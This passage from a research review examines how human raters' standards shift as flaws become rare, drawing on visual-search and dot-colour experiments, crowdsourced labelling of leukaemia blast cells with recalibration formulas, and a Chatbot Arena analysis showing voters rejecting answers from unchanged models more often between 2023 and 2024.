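A later experiment by Becker and colleagues suggested that the extra displays worked by making targets seem more common, and that feedback alone did not explain the benefit. The displays helped people find only targets like the planted ones. With more realistic images, fewer misses may come with more false alarms. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that in 2007 Wolfe's group tried seven remedies for missed weapons. Only bursts of weapon-filled bags with feedback helped, and they also produced more false alarms.

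### Checkable and uncheckable flaws

None of these experiments used AI-generated answers, although people in a separate field experiment labelled cancer cells for medical AI. The following claims about raters of AI output are therefore inferences.

For some flaws, raters can soon check whether their judgment was right, by running a test on code they think is broken or looking up a date they doubt. This resembles the feedback condition. As the model improves, most of the raters' mistakes will be false alarms, so they should become less willing to call doubtful code broken and should miss more of the remaining bugs.

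Other flaws never get such a check. The rater has no test for whether "leans in closer to the Sun" is too misleading to pass, whether an answer sounds condescending, or whether it was as helpful as it could have been. These judgments resemble those in the 2018 experiments, so in these cases we should expect the rater to become stricter as plain flaws become rare.

In the same week, a rater could report fewer problems with facts and more problems with tone than the answers justify. A manager might then conclude that the developer had improved the facts at the expense of the tone, when both had improved.

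The important factor is whether the rater learns the result, and many flaws that could be checked never are. A rater who suspects that a chatbot has invented a reference, but has no time to look for it and never learns the truth, gets no feedback. The standard is still clear, since the reference either exists or doesn't, so the medical studies, which suggest little change in either direction, are probably a better guide to this case than the dot studies.

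Feedback can also be one-sided. Wolfe notes that airport screeners learn about some false alarms when a colleague opens the suspect bag, but probably never hear about a weapon they missed. If a company rechecks only the answers that raters flag, its raters will learn about their false alarms but not their misses, which should make them even more lenient. User complaints about answers that the raters passed would have the opposite effect. Both kinds of feedback usually arrive late, and in 2021 Lyu and colleagues called for experiments with delayed or incomplete feedback because existing experiments had given complete, immediate feedback.

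A company could also give raters feedback on flaws that no test can check, by having experts agree in advance on the right verdict for a set of answers. The blood-cell study similarly took its answer key from the ratings of three pathologists, who all agreed on only 547 of the 748 images. Raters trained on these answers would learn the experts' threshold for flaws such as bad tone or misleadingness, which should keep them from gradually becoming stricter. But if almost all the answers in the training set were good, the raters would also learn to expect few flaws, and Wolfe's results suggest that they would still hesitate to flag anything the next day.

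Finally, raters have to search a long answer for errors as well as judge them. Finding a wrong figure in the twelfth paragraph is more like finding a knife in a suitcase than judging the color of a purplish dot, and a rater who hasn't found a wrong figure for weeks may stop reading closely, even without any feedback. The same rater could therefore overlook a serious error near the end of an answer and fail the answer for a slightly misleading phrase near the beginning.

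## Labelling rare cancer cells for medical AI

Medical AI often learns from images labelled by people. If those people miss rare cancer cells, a model trained on their labels may miss them too. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, using the task from the blood-cell study, in which people decide whether a white blood cell is a blast. They reanalysed a laboratory experiment published in 2021, then ran a field experiment on DiagnosUs, the app on which Wolfe had people classify skin lesions.

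In the laboratory experiment, 57 students at Vanderbilt University judged cells without feedback. In the first two blocks of 80 images, half the cells were blasts. In the next 12 blocks the share was 10% for one group and 90% for the other, and the experimenters announced it before each block. When only 10% of cells were blasts, the students missed 51.1% of them on average. Misses fell and false alarms rose as blasts became more common, and the same happened in a milder experiment in which 39 students saw shares of 25%, 50% and 75%. (The article's introduction describes false alarms as rising along with misses when blasts are rare, but its results show them falling.)

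### Majority votes under a shared bias

Companies that buy labels usually collect several for each image and use the majority answer, hoping that individual mistakes will cancel out. Epping and colleagues simulated this 100 times by drawing seven students' answers at random for each image and taking the majority answer. In most conditions, the majority made fewer mistakes than a single student. But when 10% of cells were blasts, the majority seemed to miss more blasts than a single student did, and the miss rate rose as the group grew from one student to seven.

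Simple arithmetic explains why. Suppose each person has a probability p of recognising a particular blast, and everyone answers independently. A majority of three is right if all three people are right, which has a probability of p³, or if exactly two are, which has a probability of 3p²(1 − p). One person does better than three when

p > p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

Moving everything to the left gives p(1 − p)(1 − 2p) > 0, which holds whenever p is between 0 and one half. So when individuals are right less than half the time, a vote is right less often than a single individual, and a larger group's vote is right even less often.

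| Chance that one person recognises the blast | Majority of three | Majority of seven |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 78.4% | 87.4% |
| 48.9% (the students' average) | 48.4% | 47.6% |
| 30% | 21.6% | 12.6% |

At the students' average miss rate of 51.1%, voting does little harm, raising the rate to 52.4% with seven people. But some blasts are much harder to recognise than others. If half are as easy as those in the top row and half as hard as those in the bottom row, the overall miss rate stays at 50% however many people vote, but the group misses the same hard cells almost every time. That may be worse for training AI than scattered mistakes, because a model can learn from such labels that a whole type of blast is normal.

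Epping and colleagues say that shared biases violate the independence that voting relies on. But the vote fails even when the formula assumes complete independence, so keeping raters apart would not solve the problem.

The same arithmetic applies to a group whose flaw thresholds all move together. In the invented example from the first section, a drop in the threshold raised the chance that one rater would fail the June answer from 27% to 73%. If seven raters shift this way and vote, the chance that the majority fails the answer rises from 9% to 91%. A majority verdict on a borderline answer is more repeatable than one person's, but more sensitive to a shared change in standard.

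### Changing the mix of feedback

DiagnosUs runs its labelling jobs as contests, and the top 12 places in each of these shared $125. The app told participants the right answer after each of a third of the images, and ranked them by their performance on those images. The other two thirds were the images to label, and participants got no feedback on them. The researchers knew the right answers to these too, so they could count the mistakes.

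Blasts made up 20% of the unlabelled images throughout, and either 20% or 50% of the feedback images. Some participants answered yes or no to whether a cell was a blast, and others used a slider to give the probability that it was. Epping and colleagues randomly assigned the app's users to the four conditions and analysed data from the 290 people who judged at least 200 images.

The table shows errors on the unlabelled images. The researchers produced group labels by averaging nine people's answers and counting anything above 50% as "blast". The paper's text gives figures mainly for the conditions with 20% feedback, so the entries for 50% feedback show the direction of change.

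| Blasts in feedback | Type of answer | Individual misses | Individual false alarms | Group misses | Group false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Yes or no | About 35–40% | About 10–15% | 28% | Below about 3% |
| 20% | Probability | About 35–40% | About 10–15% | Between 9% and 28% | Below about 3% |
| 50% | Yes or no | Lower | Higher | Lower | Higher |
| 50% | Probability | Lower | Higher | Lower | Higher |

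Balanced feedback therefore made people more likely to label images "blast", even though the mix of those images had not changed. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) found that people who get feedback narrow a rare category. The two results fit together because balanced feedback stops the category from seeming rare. The result also suggests that a company can adjust its raters' thresholds without changing the work.

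Balanced feedback also raised the share of blasts among all the images a participant saw from 20% to 30%, and it changed the incentives. Contestants who gave yes-or-no answers were competing on accuracy, and someone who always answered "no" would have scored 80% on feedback images with 20% blasts but only 50% on balanced ones. Some of the misses that Epping and colleagues treat as a cognitive bias may therefore have come from a sensible strategy for winning.

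Balanced feedback reduces misses but increases false alarms. A person in the middle of the ranges above misses 37.5% of blasts and wrongly flags 12.5% of normal cells. In a set of 1,000 images, 200 of them blasts, that is 75 misses and 100 false alarms. If balanced feedback moved this person to a neutral criterion without changing their sensitivity, both error rates would be about 23%, giving 46 misses and 185 false alarms. The person would find 29 more blasts but raise 85 more false alarms. This is a good trade if missing a blast is at least three times as bad as a false alarm, and Epping and colleagues recommend balanced feedback mainly when misses are worse than false alarms.

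Asking for probabilities didn't noticeably reduce individuals' misses, but it helped groups. Suppose five people give a cell a 40% chance of being a blast and four give it 90%. In a yes-or-no vote, "not blast" wins five to four. But the average probability is about 62%, so the group labels the cell a blast. Yes-or-no answers don't distinguish a doubtful no from a confident one, and that difference matters most for borderline items.

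The field experiment showed that different mixes of feedback produce different thresholds, but not how quickly a rater would adjust to a new mix, because prevalence stayed the same throughout for each rater.

### Recalibration in log-odds

A company can also leave people's thresholds alone and correct their answers afterwards. Epping and colleagues did this with a formula that turns a stated probability p into a corrected one, f(p):

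ln[f(p) / (1 − f(p))] = α ln[p / (1 − p)] + β

The slope, α, corrects for over- or underconfidence, and the intercept, β, corrects for a bias towards one answer. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) give worked examples in *Improving crowdsourcing for AI through cognitive-inspired data engineering*. With β = 0, a judgment of 20% becomes 5.9% if α = 2, which corrects for underconfidence, and 33.3% if α = 0.5, which corrects for overconfidence. A positive β raises every judgment. For example, 50% becomes 73.1% with α = 0.5 and β = 1.

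The researchers estimated α and β for each person from the feedback images, then used them to correct that person's answers on the unlabelled ones. When 20% of the feedback images were blasts, the correction seemed to backfire. Individuals' miss rate rose to 58%, while their false alarm rate fell to about 3%. Epping and colleagues say this made the prevalence effect more extreme and warn that correcting individuals can go too far.

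But the correction probably reduced the total number of mistakes. In 1,000 images, a 58% miss rate and a 3% false-alarm rate mean 116 misses and 24 false alarms, or 140 errors, compared with 175 for the person in the earlier example. When only one cell in five is a blast, a cell that looks rather suspicious to an unskilled judge is still more likely to be normal. Its calibrated probability of being a blast is then below 50%, so the researchers counted it as "not blast". Similarly, signal detection theory predicts that if the person in the example chose the criterion that minimised errors, they would miss 58% of blasts and wrongly flag 5% of normal cells. The high miss rate comes from combining calibrated probabilities with a 50% cut-off, which treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad.

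This conflict disappears when half the images are blasts. *Improving crowdsourcing* reports such an experiment, also run on DiagnosUs, in which correcting each person's answers raised the accuracy of the group labels from 88.3% to 96.7%. Those participants had leaned towards "blast", perhaps because most of those who gave an occupation worked or studied in health care, where people often regard a missed disease as worse than a false alarm. In a related experiment with novices, the correction needed only six images with known answers per person to achieve most of its benefit.

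When blasts were rare, the averages also needed correcting. After the individual corrections, groups still missed about 55% of blasts, and adding more people didn't help. About three quarters of the images with an average between 29% and 43% were blasts. The averages were too low because averaging doesn't add up evidence from different people. If nine people know that 20% of cells are blasts, and each independently raises their estimate to 36% after looking at a cell, the average is 36%. But nine such judgments together are much stronger evidence than any one of them, so the combined estimate should be higher.

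So the researchers fitted the formula again, this time to the group averages for the feedback images. Group misses fell to about 9%, with false alarms at about 3%. With α = 3 and β = 3, values chosen here for illustration, the formula turns an average of 36% into 78% and an average of 10% into 3%. The order of the images doesn't change, so for a yes-or-no label this correction simply lowers the cut-off for the average from 50% to 27%.

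A simpler method might therefore be enough. Epping and colleagues didn't apply the group correction to uncorrected probabilities, and they didn't try lowering the number of yes votes needed to call a cell a blast, for example from five of nine to three. Their results show that the full procedure works, but not which parts are necessary.

The group correction also made the labels better calibrated, meaning that the share of blasts among images labelled 70%, for example, was closer to 70%. The researchers measured calibration error by sorting the labels into ten bins and averaging the gaps between each bin's mean label and its actual share of blasts, weighted by the number of images in the bin. At both levels of feedback, labels with the group correction had the smallest error and labels with only individual corrections had the largest. Uncorrected labels, whether from yes-or-no votes or from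 probabilities, fell in between in all four conditions.

Balanced feedback and recalibration can interfere with each other. A formula fitted to images that are half blasts builds in that rate, so its probabilities are too high for a queue with 20% blasts. One remedy is to subtract ln 4, or about 1.39, from the corrected log-odds. Another is to fit the formula to a separate set of known images with a realistic mix. Epping and colleagues recommend keeping such a set to monitor raters, alongside a feedback set whose mix the company chooses to counteract bias.

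All of these corrections require examples with known correct answers. A company could fit the formula for raters of chatbot answers using answers with known factual errors. If it did the same with misleading phrases, the formula would pull the raters towards the threshold of whoever wrote the answer key.

### The networks trained on the labels

Epping and colleagues then trained 100 neural networks on each set of group labels, starting each time from GoogLeNet, a network already trained on everyday photographs. They tested the networks on cells left out of training and scored them against the experts' verdicts.

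The networks' errors largely followed those in the labels. They missed more blasts when the labels came from people whose feedback contained few blasts. With that feedback, the networks missed fewer blasts when people gave probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers, and the fewest when the labels had the group correction. A rater's threshold can therefore carry over into a model, which applies it to images no rater has seen.

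The networks didn't reproduce every labelling mistake. Those trained on yes-or-no labels from the condition with 20% feedback missed 24% of blasts, while the labels themselves missed 28%. This is probably because some labelling mistakes are haphazard, so a network that learns what blasts usually look like won't repeat them. *Improving crowdsourcing* found a larger gain when novices judged balanced images. Their labels were 73.5% accurate, and the networks trained on them were 81.1% accurate. In the experiment with rare blasts, the networks improved on their labels except when the labels had only individual corrections. Those labels missed more than half of all blasts, so training could hardly filter out the misses as haphazard errors.

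Calibration got worse in training for every set of labels. So even if the labels were well calibrated, someone would need to check the network's output probabilities again, and perhaps correct them, before a doctor relied on them.

### The puzzle of known prevalence

The Vanderbilt students missed rare blasts even though they got no feedback in the main task. This laboratory result doesn't fit the simple rule that people narrow a rare category when they get feedback and widen it when they don't.

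The students did get feedback during practice, but practice can't have taught all of them that blasts were rare. *Prevalence induced Biases in Medical Image Decision-making* (Trueblood, 2019) describes an experiment with 25%, 50% and 75% blasts, in which students practised with feedback at each of those shares. But students in the 10% group practised on a block that was half blasts, according to *Behavioral Science Contributions to Medical Image Decision-making* (Trueblood, 2022).

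A more promising explanation is that the experimenters announced the exact share of blasts. The novices in the 2025 blood-cell study also practised with feedback on an even mix, but nobody told them how common blasts were in the main task. Without further feedback, they became no more reluctant to say "blast" when the share fell to 20%. The studies differ in other ways, including how rare the blasts were, so this comparison is only suggestive.

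Trueblood's analysis suggests how an announcement could have this effect. She fitted a version of the drift-diffusion model and found that prevalence mainly changed the point from which the students began accumulating evidence. A student who expects few blasts leans towards "not blast" before the image appears. Among 19 laboratory professionals, prevalence instead seemed to change how they evaluated the image, though she tested them only with 50% and 90% blasts. Both changes shift the criterion, c, so researchers can't use signal detection theory to distinguish them.

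Knowing about prevalence isn't enough to prevent the shift, however. In the second 2018 dot study, Levari and colleagues told students that blue dots would "definitely decrease", and the students still called more of the purplish dots blue.

Those students knew that blue dots would decrease but not by how much, so they had no expected number to check their answers against. By contrast, a student who is told that 10% of cells are blasts, and who has just flagged 30 out of 80, can tell that some of the flags must be wrong.

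The other difference is that a cell either is a blast or isn't, while no fact determines where blue begins. Having a right answer doesn't guarantee that people will be cautious about reporting something rare, since the novices in *Hip fracture or not?* said "fracture" more readily when fractures were rare. But it gives an announced percentage a definite meaning. Researchers could separate the two explanations by telling people that exactly 6 of the next 100 dots will be blue. They would first have to decide which dots count as blue, though, and people could infer something about that decision from the announcement.

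People who rate chatbot answers are often in the same position as the students who judged dots. They may hear that a new model makes fewer mistakes, but nobody can tell them that exactly 6% of its answers are misleading without first deciding how bad an answer has to be to count as misleading.

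## Blind votes on unchanged chatbots, 2023 to 2024

Chatbot Arena is the closest thing to a field test of concept change in people who judge chatbot answers. Its visitors kept voting on answers from many of the same AI models as better models arrived. Chen and colleagues analysed 1,260,967 of these votes and found that people rejected the answers of unchanged models more and more often. However, nobody controlled what the voters had seen, so it is hard to tell whether this is the effect found in experiments with dots or a similar one.

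### Four buttons and no names

A visitor to Arena types any question and gets answers from two models, labelled only "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation before voting with one of four buttons. Two of them pick a winner, the third declares a tie, and the fourth, "both are bad", rejects both answers. Only after the vote does the site reveal which models wrote them.

Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* that the site asks for comparisons because it is hard to get so many different people to apply one grading scale. The fourth button reintroduces this difficulty because voters need some idea of how good an answer has to be before they can press it. Arena therefore collects both comparative and absolute verdicts.

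Hiding the names matters because reputation can affect ratings. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 people do three tasks with a GPT or Claude model. They described the model accurately to a third of the people, as a stronger model to another third, and as a weaker one to the rest. Before using it, people who expected a stronger model rated its intelligence 5.46 out of 7 on average, and those who expected a weaker one rated it 4.79. The gap narrowed with use but didn't close. The description made no difference to the quality of the work. Arena's voters can't form such expectations of a particular model unless they recognise it by its style.

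### Holding the models still

Companies sometimes change the model behind a chatbot without changing the product's name, so a chatbot that seems to have got worse may really have got worse. Chen and colleagues therefore kept only frozen models, whose version is fixed. Of the 129 models on Arena between May 2023 and August 2024, 33 were dated snapshots such as gpt-4-0613, which companies publish as unchanging versions. Another 73 were open-weight models, which their developers had published as a single fixed version. The researchers excluded the other 23, such as gemini-pro, because their names can refer to a changing model. That left 2,231 pairs of frozen models that had been matched against each other on the site.

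The main calculation compares each pair only with itself:

chance of "both are bad" = the pair's own level + β × months since May 2023

Each pair has its own level, which reflects how good its two models are, and all pairs share the slope β. A pair of weak models raises β only if voters reject it more often later than earlier. If β isn't zero, the cause must be the voters, their questions, or the platform, including how it ran the models.

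### Harsher verdicts on the same pairs

β was 1.71 percentage points a month, with a standard error of 0.18, and 17.1% of all votes on frozen pairs were "both are bad". For 2024 alone, β was 1.91. The rise is also visible without a statistical model. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes both in May–October 2023 and in February–August 2024, and rejections rose in every one of them, from 15.5% to 23.3% on average. The later votes came about 5.3 months after the earlier ones, so this is a rise of roughly 1.5 points a month.

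The speed of the drift is less certain than its direction. Chen and colleagues convert their main estimate into about 21 points a year. But when they estimated each calendar month separately instead of fitting a line, August 2024 was 17.8 points above May 2023, which is about 1.2 points a month, or 14 a year. The few pairs that people judged over at least six months give a similar figure of 1.10 points a month. 92% of the votes came from 2024, and half of all votes were on pairs judged over about two months or less. The main estimate therefore mostly describes changes over short periods in 2024, and extending it to a year or more probably exaggerates the drift.

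The extra rejections replaced votes for a winner, which fell by 1.62 points a month, while ties stayed level. When voters picked a winner, they chose the stronger model (the one with the better overall record on Arena) about two thirds of the time. This share had no trend in 2024 (0.00 points a month, standard error 0.13). The data are consistent with a change of up to 1.9 points in either direction over those seven and a half months, while rejections rose by about 14 points.

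Comparative verdicts were less steady in 2023. In the first months, the stronger model's share fell as much as 9.4 points below its May 2023 level, and from December it stayed 4 to 6 points below. The early votes were few and covered a small set of early models, so the fall may not mean much. But the evidence that comparisons held steady while absolute verdicts drifted covers only the period from December 2023.

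### A higher threshold or a closer look

In the threshold model from the first section, a voter rejects both answers when the better one falls below the threshold r. The table extends that section's example by adding a voter who reads more closely.

| Voter | First answer | Second answer | Threshold r | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 6.2 | 6.6 | 6 | Second is better |
| With a higher threshold | 6.2 | 6.6 | 7 | Both are bad |
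| Reading more closely | 5.2 | 5.6 | 6 | Both are bad |

The voter in the last row still accepts anything that scores 6, but now takes a point off each answer for a fault they have noticed in it. This voter presses the same button as the voter with the higher threshold, so the two can't be told apart by their votes.

Either change could be small. Suppose the quality of the better answer is normally distributed across questions. If voters reject 15.5% of pairs, their threshold is 1.02 standard deviations below the mean, and if they reject 23.3%, it is 0.73 below. A shift of less than a third of a standard deviation would therefore be enough to cause the 50% rise in rejections of the fourteen pairs.

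The comparative votes are weak evidence for a higher threshold rather than closer reading. If voters had been reading more closely, they should have picked the stronger model more often, and in 2024 they didn't. However, voters had also begun to reject some pairs outright, so the pairs that still produced a winner in August may have differed from those in January. That difference could hide an improvement in their reading.

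Chen and colleagues suggest using answers with planted flaws to separate the two explanations. If voters also marked the flaws they noticed, a researcher could check whether later voters found more of them or were just less willing to accept the ones that earlier voters had found.

### The same voters and new ones

Ratings of an unchanged product often fall because different people are rating it. Early buyers, for example, tend to be enthusiasts, and later ones are harder to please. If this were the only change on Arena, voters who stayed would have kept the same standard. Chen and colleagues tested this by following individual voters, identified by a scrambled version of their network address.

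| Votes compared | Rise in "both are bad" per month | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All votes on the same pair | 1.71 | 0.18 |
| The same voter over at least a month | 1.90 | 0.13 |
| The same voter on the same pair, over a month apart | 2.30 | 0.68 |
| First recorded votes only, by month of arrival | 1.25 | 0.13 |

If each address represents one person, the same voters became harsher, so a changing crowd can't be the whole explanation. But people in an office or a university may share an address, and those people can change. This problem is greatest for the tightest comparison in the table, which looks at the same voter judging the same pair of chatbots. Arena chooses the pairs, so an address that was shown the same pair more than a month apart probably belongs to a very active voter or to several people. Only 1,292 addresses qualified for this comparison.

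Newcomers also became harsher. By August 2024, a person's first recorded vote on a given pair was 11.6 percentage points more likely to be "both are bad" than a first vote in May 2023. That is about two thirds of the rise for all voters, so most of the drift was already present in people's first votes.

Some of these newcomers may have been regular visitors with a new address, but this can't explain much of the difference. In the same month, votes cast after at least ten earlier ones were only 2.56 points more likely to be rejections than votes from less experienced addresses. Address changes would also shrink this measured gap, so the true effect of experience is probably larger, but it would have to be several times larger to account for the 11.6 points.

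Two studies of people who knew which chatbot they were using suggest the opposite. In a survey, *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) found that people who had used ChatGPT for longer were slightly more satisfied with it (a correlation of 0.18 among 139 users). *Trapped by Expectations* (2025) found that frequent ChatGPT users more often said that an answer met or exceeded their expectations. Dissatisfied people stop using a product, which leaves the satisfied ones to answer surveys, and frequent users may also have learned which questions a chatbot handles well. Comparing the same voters over time avoids the first problem better than comparing long-standing users with recent ones. Still, these results are a reason not to assume that everyone who uses AI becomes harder to please.

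### A reference that moves slowly

If people judged each answer mainly against the last few they had seen, as in Wilson's model, voters should have been harsher just after seeing a strong model. Arena data can test this because the site, not the voter, chooses which models appear. Chen and colleagues found no such effect. For each additional 100 Arena rating points held by the better model in a voter's previous battle, the chance of a "both are bad" vote fell by 0.11 percentage points (standard error 0.09). When they compared each voter's votes only with that voter's other votes, the chance fell by 0.25 percentage points, so verdicts were slightly milder after a strong model.

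From month to month, rejections of the same pair rose by 7.32 points for every 100-point rise in the average rating of models on the site. If this trend came from a short memory of the last few battles, and their influence faded as quickly as that of past answers did in the study of older adults, the most recent battle would carry about 55% of the weight. A previous opponent 100 points stronger should then have added about 4 points to rejections, but the data rule out even a tenth of that.

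The test covers only people who voted more than once. Their previous battle may have been days earlier and on an unrelated subject, and a model's rating is a rough guide to the quality of any one answer. These problems would make a real effect look smaller, but they are unlikely to hide a 4-point effect completely.

Chen and colleagues instead favour adaptation-level theory, which the psychologist Harry Helson developed from the 1930s onwards. Edwards (2018), in *Harry Helson's Adaptation-Level Theory, Happiness Treadmills, and Behavioral Economics*, traces how an idea about colour vision spread from there to the rest of psychology and eventually to economics. Helson held that people judge a thing against an adaptation level, which pools their past experience of similar things. *Theories of contextual judgement* writes this as

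J = f(x, C̄)

where x is the present item and C̄ is the average of the earlier ones. The judgment J rises with x and falls with C̄.

The simplest version is J = x − C̄. Suppose someone has read 200 chatbot answers with an average quality of 5. An answer of quality 6 then gets a J of +1. Over the next year, the person reads 600 more answers with an average quality of 7, raising the overall average to 6.5. The same answer now gets −0.5. A single answer of quality 9 would raise the average of those 800 by only 0.003, so the last battle makes no visible difference even though the standard has risen by 1.5 points over the year.

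This also explains the newcomers, if they had used other chatbots before they first voted. Someone who first visited Arena in August 2024 could have used steadily better models elsewhere for more than a year. The vote log doesn't record earlier chatbot use, so this remains an assumption.

A plain average is probably too simple a model of raters' standards, since range-frequency theory better fits the laboratory results on widening the range. The Arena votes can't be used to choose between the two theories, because a sense of range and rank built up over months would also produce a slow drift and harsh judgments from newcomers. The votes do count against any theory in which the standard depends only on the current session.

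### Better models, about as many complaints

Between May 2023 and August 2024, the average rating of the models in Arena's battles rose from 823 to 1,067. The ratings use the Elo scale from chess, on which the stronger side's expected score is

1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400))

where Δ is the difference in ratings and a tie counts as half a win. Putting in the gap between the two averages gives about 80%. Chen and colleagues, who averaged over every pairing of a model from May 2023 with one from August 2024, got 78%. Four fifths of the models' appearances in August 2024 were by models that outranked everything on the site in May 2023.

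Yet the rejection rate across all battles, not just those between frozen models, barely changed, going from 19.4% in May 2023 to 20.6% in August 2024. Chen and colleagues compare this to a treadmill, after the "hedonic treadmill", a theory in psychology that people get used to improvements in their lives and end up no happier than before.

The choice of months exaggerates the change. The monthly share ranged from 13.8% to 20.6%, and August 2024 was the highest month. On 7 August, daily traffic rose from about 5,800 battles to 7,500, and rejections of frozen pairs jumped by 8.7 points. A new OpenAI model, chatgpt-4o-latest, appeared on the site at the same time. The jump was too sudden to come from a gradual change in standards, but an influx of different visitors or questions could explain it. If the jump affected all battles equally, August's share would have been about 15% without it.

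A fall from 19.4% to 15% would still be small given how much the models improved, but the drift can explain why it wasn't larger. Voters in August 2024 were 17.8 percentage points more likely to reject a given frozen pair than voters in May 2023. Subtracting this from August's 20.6% suggests that voters with May's standard would have rejected both answers only about 3% of the time. (The jump in the final week is in both figures, so it cancels out.) This is a rough estimate, because the drift may have varied between pairs and nobody in May 2023 could have voted on the models of August 2024. But if it is approximately right, most of the improvement did not show up in the complaint rate.

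### How well concept change fits

In some ways this resembles the dot experiments on a larger scale. Plainly bad answers became rarer, but people rejected more of the answers they would once have accepted, so the overall rate of "bad" verdicts didn't reflect the progress. Arena tells voters the models' names but never whether a verdict was right, and people in the laboratory widened a rare category when they got no feedback. *Context-dependent categorization* treats the 2018 experiment with threatening faces and Helson's 1947 work on judging weights as examples of a general pattern, in which the category people give an item depends on what else they have encountered. The Arena votes are plausibly another example.

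A student in the dot experiments judged 800 or 1,000 items in one sitting, whereas Arena's log has 1.8 million votes from about 492,000 addresses, an average of fewer than four each. Most of those voters can't have changed their standard while judging, so they must have brought it with them, as the harsh first votes suggest.

The best answers on Arena also improved, whereas in the laboratory the bluest dots looked the same and only their frequency changed. A person who has seen an excellent answer may stop accepting mediocre ones even if bad answers are as common as ever, and prevalence wouldn't have caused that change of standard. On Arena, bad answers became rarer while the best ones improved, so the votes aren't enough to separate the two effects.

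The votes also can't separate the improvement of AI from other changes over the same period. The models' average rating rose almost linearly, with a correlation of 0.99 with the date, so anything else that grew steadily over those months would fit the votes equally well. For instance, people may have grown used to talking to a computer, or begun to rely on chatbots for work where mistakes had consequences.

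Chen and colleagues propose an experiment in which people use either stronger or weaker AI and then rate the same saved answers, with a follow-up to see how long any difference lasts. To test prevalence specifically, the experimenters would also have to vary the share of bad answers while keeping the best answers equally good.

### Questions, servers and page changes

Harder questions could produce the same results without any change in the voters' standards. People may ask harder questions once they have learned what chatbots can do, and newcomers in 2024 may have started with harder questions than newcomers in 2023. Chen and colleagues could not read the questions, because the log contains no text. It records the language, whether a question involved code or mathematics, and seven tags for features such as complexity and the need for specialist knowledge. The same language model assigned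 all the tags afterward, so their meaning didn't change over the period.

Adjusting for these features and for the length and number of turns of the conversation lowered the trend only from 1.71 to 1.57 points a month. The trend was 1.30 on easy, single-turn questions in English. It was 1.61 on questions marked in the log as asked by many people, but that estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 0.96.

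All the recorded features together explain only about 2% of the variation in votes within a pair, so hidden features could explain much more. Chen and colleagues calculated that if the hidden features were as closely tied to the trend as the recorded ones, the questions as a whole would have to explain 23% of the variation to account for the entire trend. If the questions explained 10%, a trend of 0.98 points a month would remain. Hidden difficulty would therefore have to be large to explain the whole trend, though a moderate amount could explain part of it. For example, someone who knows the weak points of chatbots can ask a short, plain question that both models answer badly, and the tags might not capture its difficulty.

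Other work on Arena votes suggests that changes in the questions may affect the results. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that draws were 37% more likely on the easiest questions, while the gap in strength between the two models made almost no difference. The paper did not separate ties from "both are bad" votes, so it doesn't show how much hard questions raise the rate of "both are bad" votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critique of Arena, argues that old comparisons stop representing current performance as questions change and models are retired. Comparing each pair of models with itself accounts for the retired models but not for the changing questions.

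A frozen model could also have become worse if the company running it changed its hidden instructions or limited the length of its answers. Chen and colleagues looked for signs of this in answer length. Only 8 of the 40 models they checked passed a strict stability test. The answers of llama-3-70b-instruct, for example, grew by 5.9% a month. Among the eight stable models, rejections rose by 1.16 points a month, about a third less than in the full data.

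That could mean that changes in how companies ran the models explain a third of the drift. It could also be because people rejected the stable models less often to begin with, since a given shift in threshold has less effect when few answers are near it. The table therefore also gives each trend as a share of the average rejection rate in the same votes.

| Votes included | "Both are bad", average | Rise per month, in points | Rise as a share of the average |
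|---|---|---|---|
| All frozen pairs | 17.1% | 1.71 | 10% |
| Easy English questions | 14.7% | 1.30 | 9% |
| Dated OpenAI and Anthropic snapshots | 13.0% | 1.41 | 11% |
| Open-weight models | 23.2% | 2.12 | 9% |
| Models with stable answer length | 11.9% | 1.16 | 10% |
| Pairs judged over six months or more | 12.4% | 1.10 | 9% |
| Weakest third of pairs | 20.4% | 1.63 | 8% |
| Strongest third of pairs | 14.5% | 1.75 | 12% |
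| All, allowing for a jump at every page change | 17.1% | 1.03 | 6% |

On this measure, neither the stable models nor the easy questions differ from the rest. The low figure in the last row comes from a test for effects of the website's design. Arena's programmers changed the voting page's code 56 times during the period, and a new layout could make people more likely to press a particular button. The test allows for a jump at each change, so it measures the trend only between changes, which were often a few days apart. The estimate is imprecise (standard error 0.31) and is compatible with a trend of either 0.5 or 1.6. When Chen and colleagues allowed for jumps only at the eleven largest changes, the trend rose to 2.61. Page design may have affected the size of the drift, but it doesn't seem to have caused it.

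### Subtracting the shared drift

Chen and colleagues also asked whether verdicts on some frozen models could correct the verdicts on others. For each of the 18 frozen models with at least 10,000 votes over at least four months, they estimated how much harsher each month's votes were, using only frozen pairs that didn't include that model. They then subtracted these monthly estimates from the verdicts on the model's own pairs.

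Suppose voters reject both answers in 15% of a model's battles in January and 21% in May. If the rejection rate for the other frozen pairs also rose by 6 percentage points, the corrected figure for May is 15%, and the model has held steady. Without the correction, a manager might conclude that the model had deteriorated.

Before the correction, rejections rose significantly for 17 of the 18 models, and the average increase across all 18 was 1.40 points a month. After the correction, the average increase was 0.19 points a month. Rejections still rose significantly for three models and fell significantly for one. Someone monitoring each model separately would have concluded that nearly all of them were getting worse, when they were mostly following a common trend.

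The test makes it unlikely that 17 models each deteriorated for separate reasons, but it doesn't show that the voters caused the trend. Harder questions or a new page layout would also affect all models at about the same time, and the subtraction would remove those effects just as well. The test may still be enough for a company that only wants to know whether its own model has changed, and the correction works whatever made voters harsher.

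The drift can also affect rankings that seem to depend only on comparisons. Tang and colleagues explain that Arena-style rating systems treat a draw as a sign that two models are equally good and move their ratings closer together. If a leaderboard counts "both are bad" as a draw, stricter voters produce more draws, which pull the ratings of strong and weak models together. When Tang and colleagues ignored draws in updating the ratings, the ratings predicted later votes 0.5% to 3% better on average, depending on the rating system.

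### Votes after August 2024

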